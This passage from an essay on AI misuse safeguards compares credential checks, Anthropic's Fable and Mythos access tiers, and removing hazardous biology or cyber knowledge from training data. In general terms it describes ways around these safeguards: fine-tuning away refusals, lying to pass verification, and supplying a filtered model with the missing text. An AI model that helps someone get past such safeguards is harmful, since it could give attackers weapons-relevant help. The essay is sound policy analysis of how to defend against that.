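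He makes a good case that such a scheme can only help people whom the system now refuses. If the company asks for credentials only when it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users can either accept the refusal or prove who they are. The effect on safety is less clear, because the company would give out answers it had withheld from everyone. Whether that is safe depends on how hard the credentials are to get.

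Requiring credentials for answers that are freely available today would burden legitimate users more. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that an identity check costs less than $2 per user. But a virologist might run into the rule all day, even though most people would never notice it. Researchers in countries without a recognised biosafety certificate might not be able to qualify at all, so Wybitul suggests approving them manually.

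A credential also reveals only part of the context, which is the same problem as Datta's missing parameter. The credential identifies the recipient, and perhaps their profession, but a certified virologist can still misuse an answer.

Contextual integrity applies literally here, because a log that links a named scientist to their questions is personal information. It could expose unpublished research or make an innocent project look suspicious. The scientist gives it to the AI company on the condition that the company uses it to prevent attacks. Selling it to a competitor would break that condition as clearly as Calder's clinic broke hers. Wybitul recognises the danger of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and logging methods that protect users' identities.

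### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic now runs a system of roughly this kind. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users, with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos through one of two verification programs. Both cost the same, so Mythos customers are getting different permissions rather than a more capable model.

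Li and colleagues suggested a similar division in 2024, with an unlearned model for the public and the original for approved users such as security professionals and virologists. In Anthropic's version, which doesn't depend on unlearning, if a safeguard flags a question to Fable, the question usually goes to a weaker model that Anthropic considers less useful to an attacker, and that model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged biology questions to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8.

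Anthropic released an earlier version, Fable 5, with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions, because it judged the model could give an attacker abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the model for everybody by weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules its classifiers learn from, with advice from inside and outside experts, and retrained the classifiers. Biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often.

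That figure measures how much less the safeguards interfere with users, not how many dangerous questions get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. The update mainly helped patients, students and doctors. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

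It is hard to tell how much Fable's safeguards still hinder scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on one test of scientific research, and attributes such gaps to the safeguards. But the test covers more than biology. For protein design, where one would expect a larger gap, the page lists a score only for Mythos.

According to Anthropic, the cybersecurity program has had three levels of access since October 2026, and security professionals don't need it for everyday work on secure software. Requests to develop ransomware stay blocked even for verified customers, according to a copy of an email from Anthropic (2026) to a customer, posted on the website Fintable. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for working ransomware, so a rule based only on content comes close to the norm. For techniques that both defenders and attackers use,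 Anthropic considers who is asking.

The safeguards depend on monitoring, and by default customers of both Fable and Mythos have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic is developing a version in which prompts and answers stay on the customer's systems while automated checks run on them. That would reduce the loss of privacy but not eliminate it.

### When removal is worth the loss

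The case for removal is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't verify users' accounts, review their logs or divert their questions to a weaker model. Users can delete any filter that comes with the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. Further training easily undoes refusals and unlearning, so the most durable protection that O'Brien and colleagues tested was keeping hazardous text out of the original training data.

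This also limits what access control can achieve for companies that keep their weights private. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that downloadable models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones. If the developers of downloadable models don't filter hazardous material out of their training data, an attacker whom Anthropic turns away may only have to wait for one of those models to become capable enough to help.

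Another argument for removal is that attackers lie to get access. Verification makes lying harder, but it is much more likely to stop an amateur than a government laboratory, which can supply its staff with real certificates and a plausible vaccine project. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several governments probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

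The size of the possible harm also favors forgetting. By the calculation used earlier for court files, forgetting is the better rule when a leak could cause something as bad as an epidemic, even if nearly every request is appropriate. A safeguard that works 99% of the time may be adequate for a phone number, but it isn't for a weapon, which needs to succeed only once.

That argument points in the right direction but leaves out some of the harm. Refusing a vaccine researcher can be more than a minor inconvenience, because the work might prevent the same kind of catastrophe. Removal also doesn't eliminate the risk, since an attacker can find the missing text and give it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a search tool which finds dangerous text gives an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could have searched without the model. This seems right if the model only repeats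 what it finds, but is less reassuring if the model can combine several papers and correct the attacker's mistakes.

The balance also differs between fields. Li and colleagues warn that scientific knowledge often has both good and bad uses, especially in cybersecurity, where unlearning may harm defenders as much as attackers. A company can repair its software once someone shows it the flaw, and many people do that work. Far fewer people need detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more transmissible, and nobody can withdraw a pathogen after its release. For downloadable models, there is therefore a strong case for filtering out a narrow part of biology, but removing hacking knowledge would take away much that people need to protect computers. Where a company controls access to its model, verifying users is usually better than removing knowledge in both fields, as long as verification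 stays strict for the most dangerous biology.

A developer may be able to both remove hazardous knowledge and restrict who may use it. The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use hazardous material it reads. O'Brien and colleagues suggest making use of this by keeping the material in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users. The vaccine researcher would then get an answer that the public could not. Anyone who stole the weights would get a model that had never learned the material, whereas anyone who stole the model behind Fable would also have Mythos. But so far, filtered models have only been shown to pick the right answer when an abstract contains it. A researcher would need the model to reason across dozens of papers in a subject it had never been trained on.
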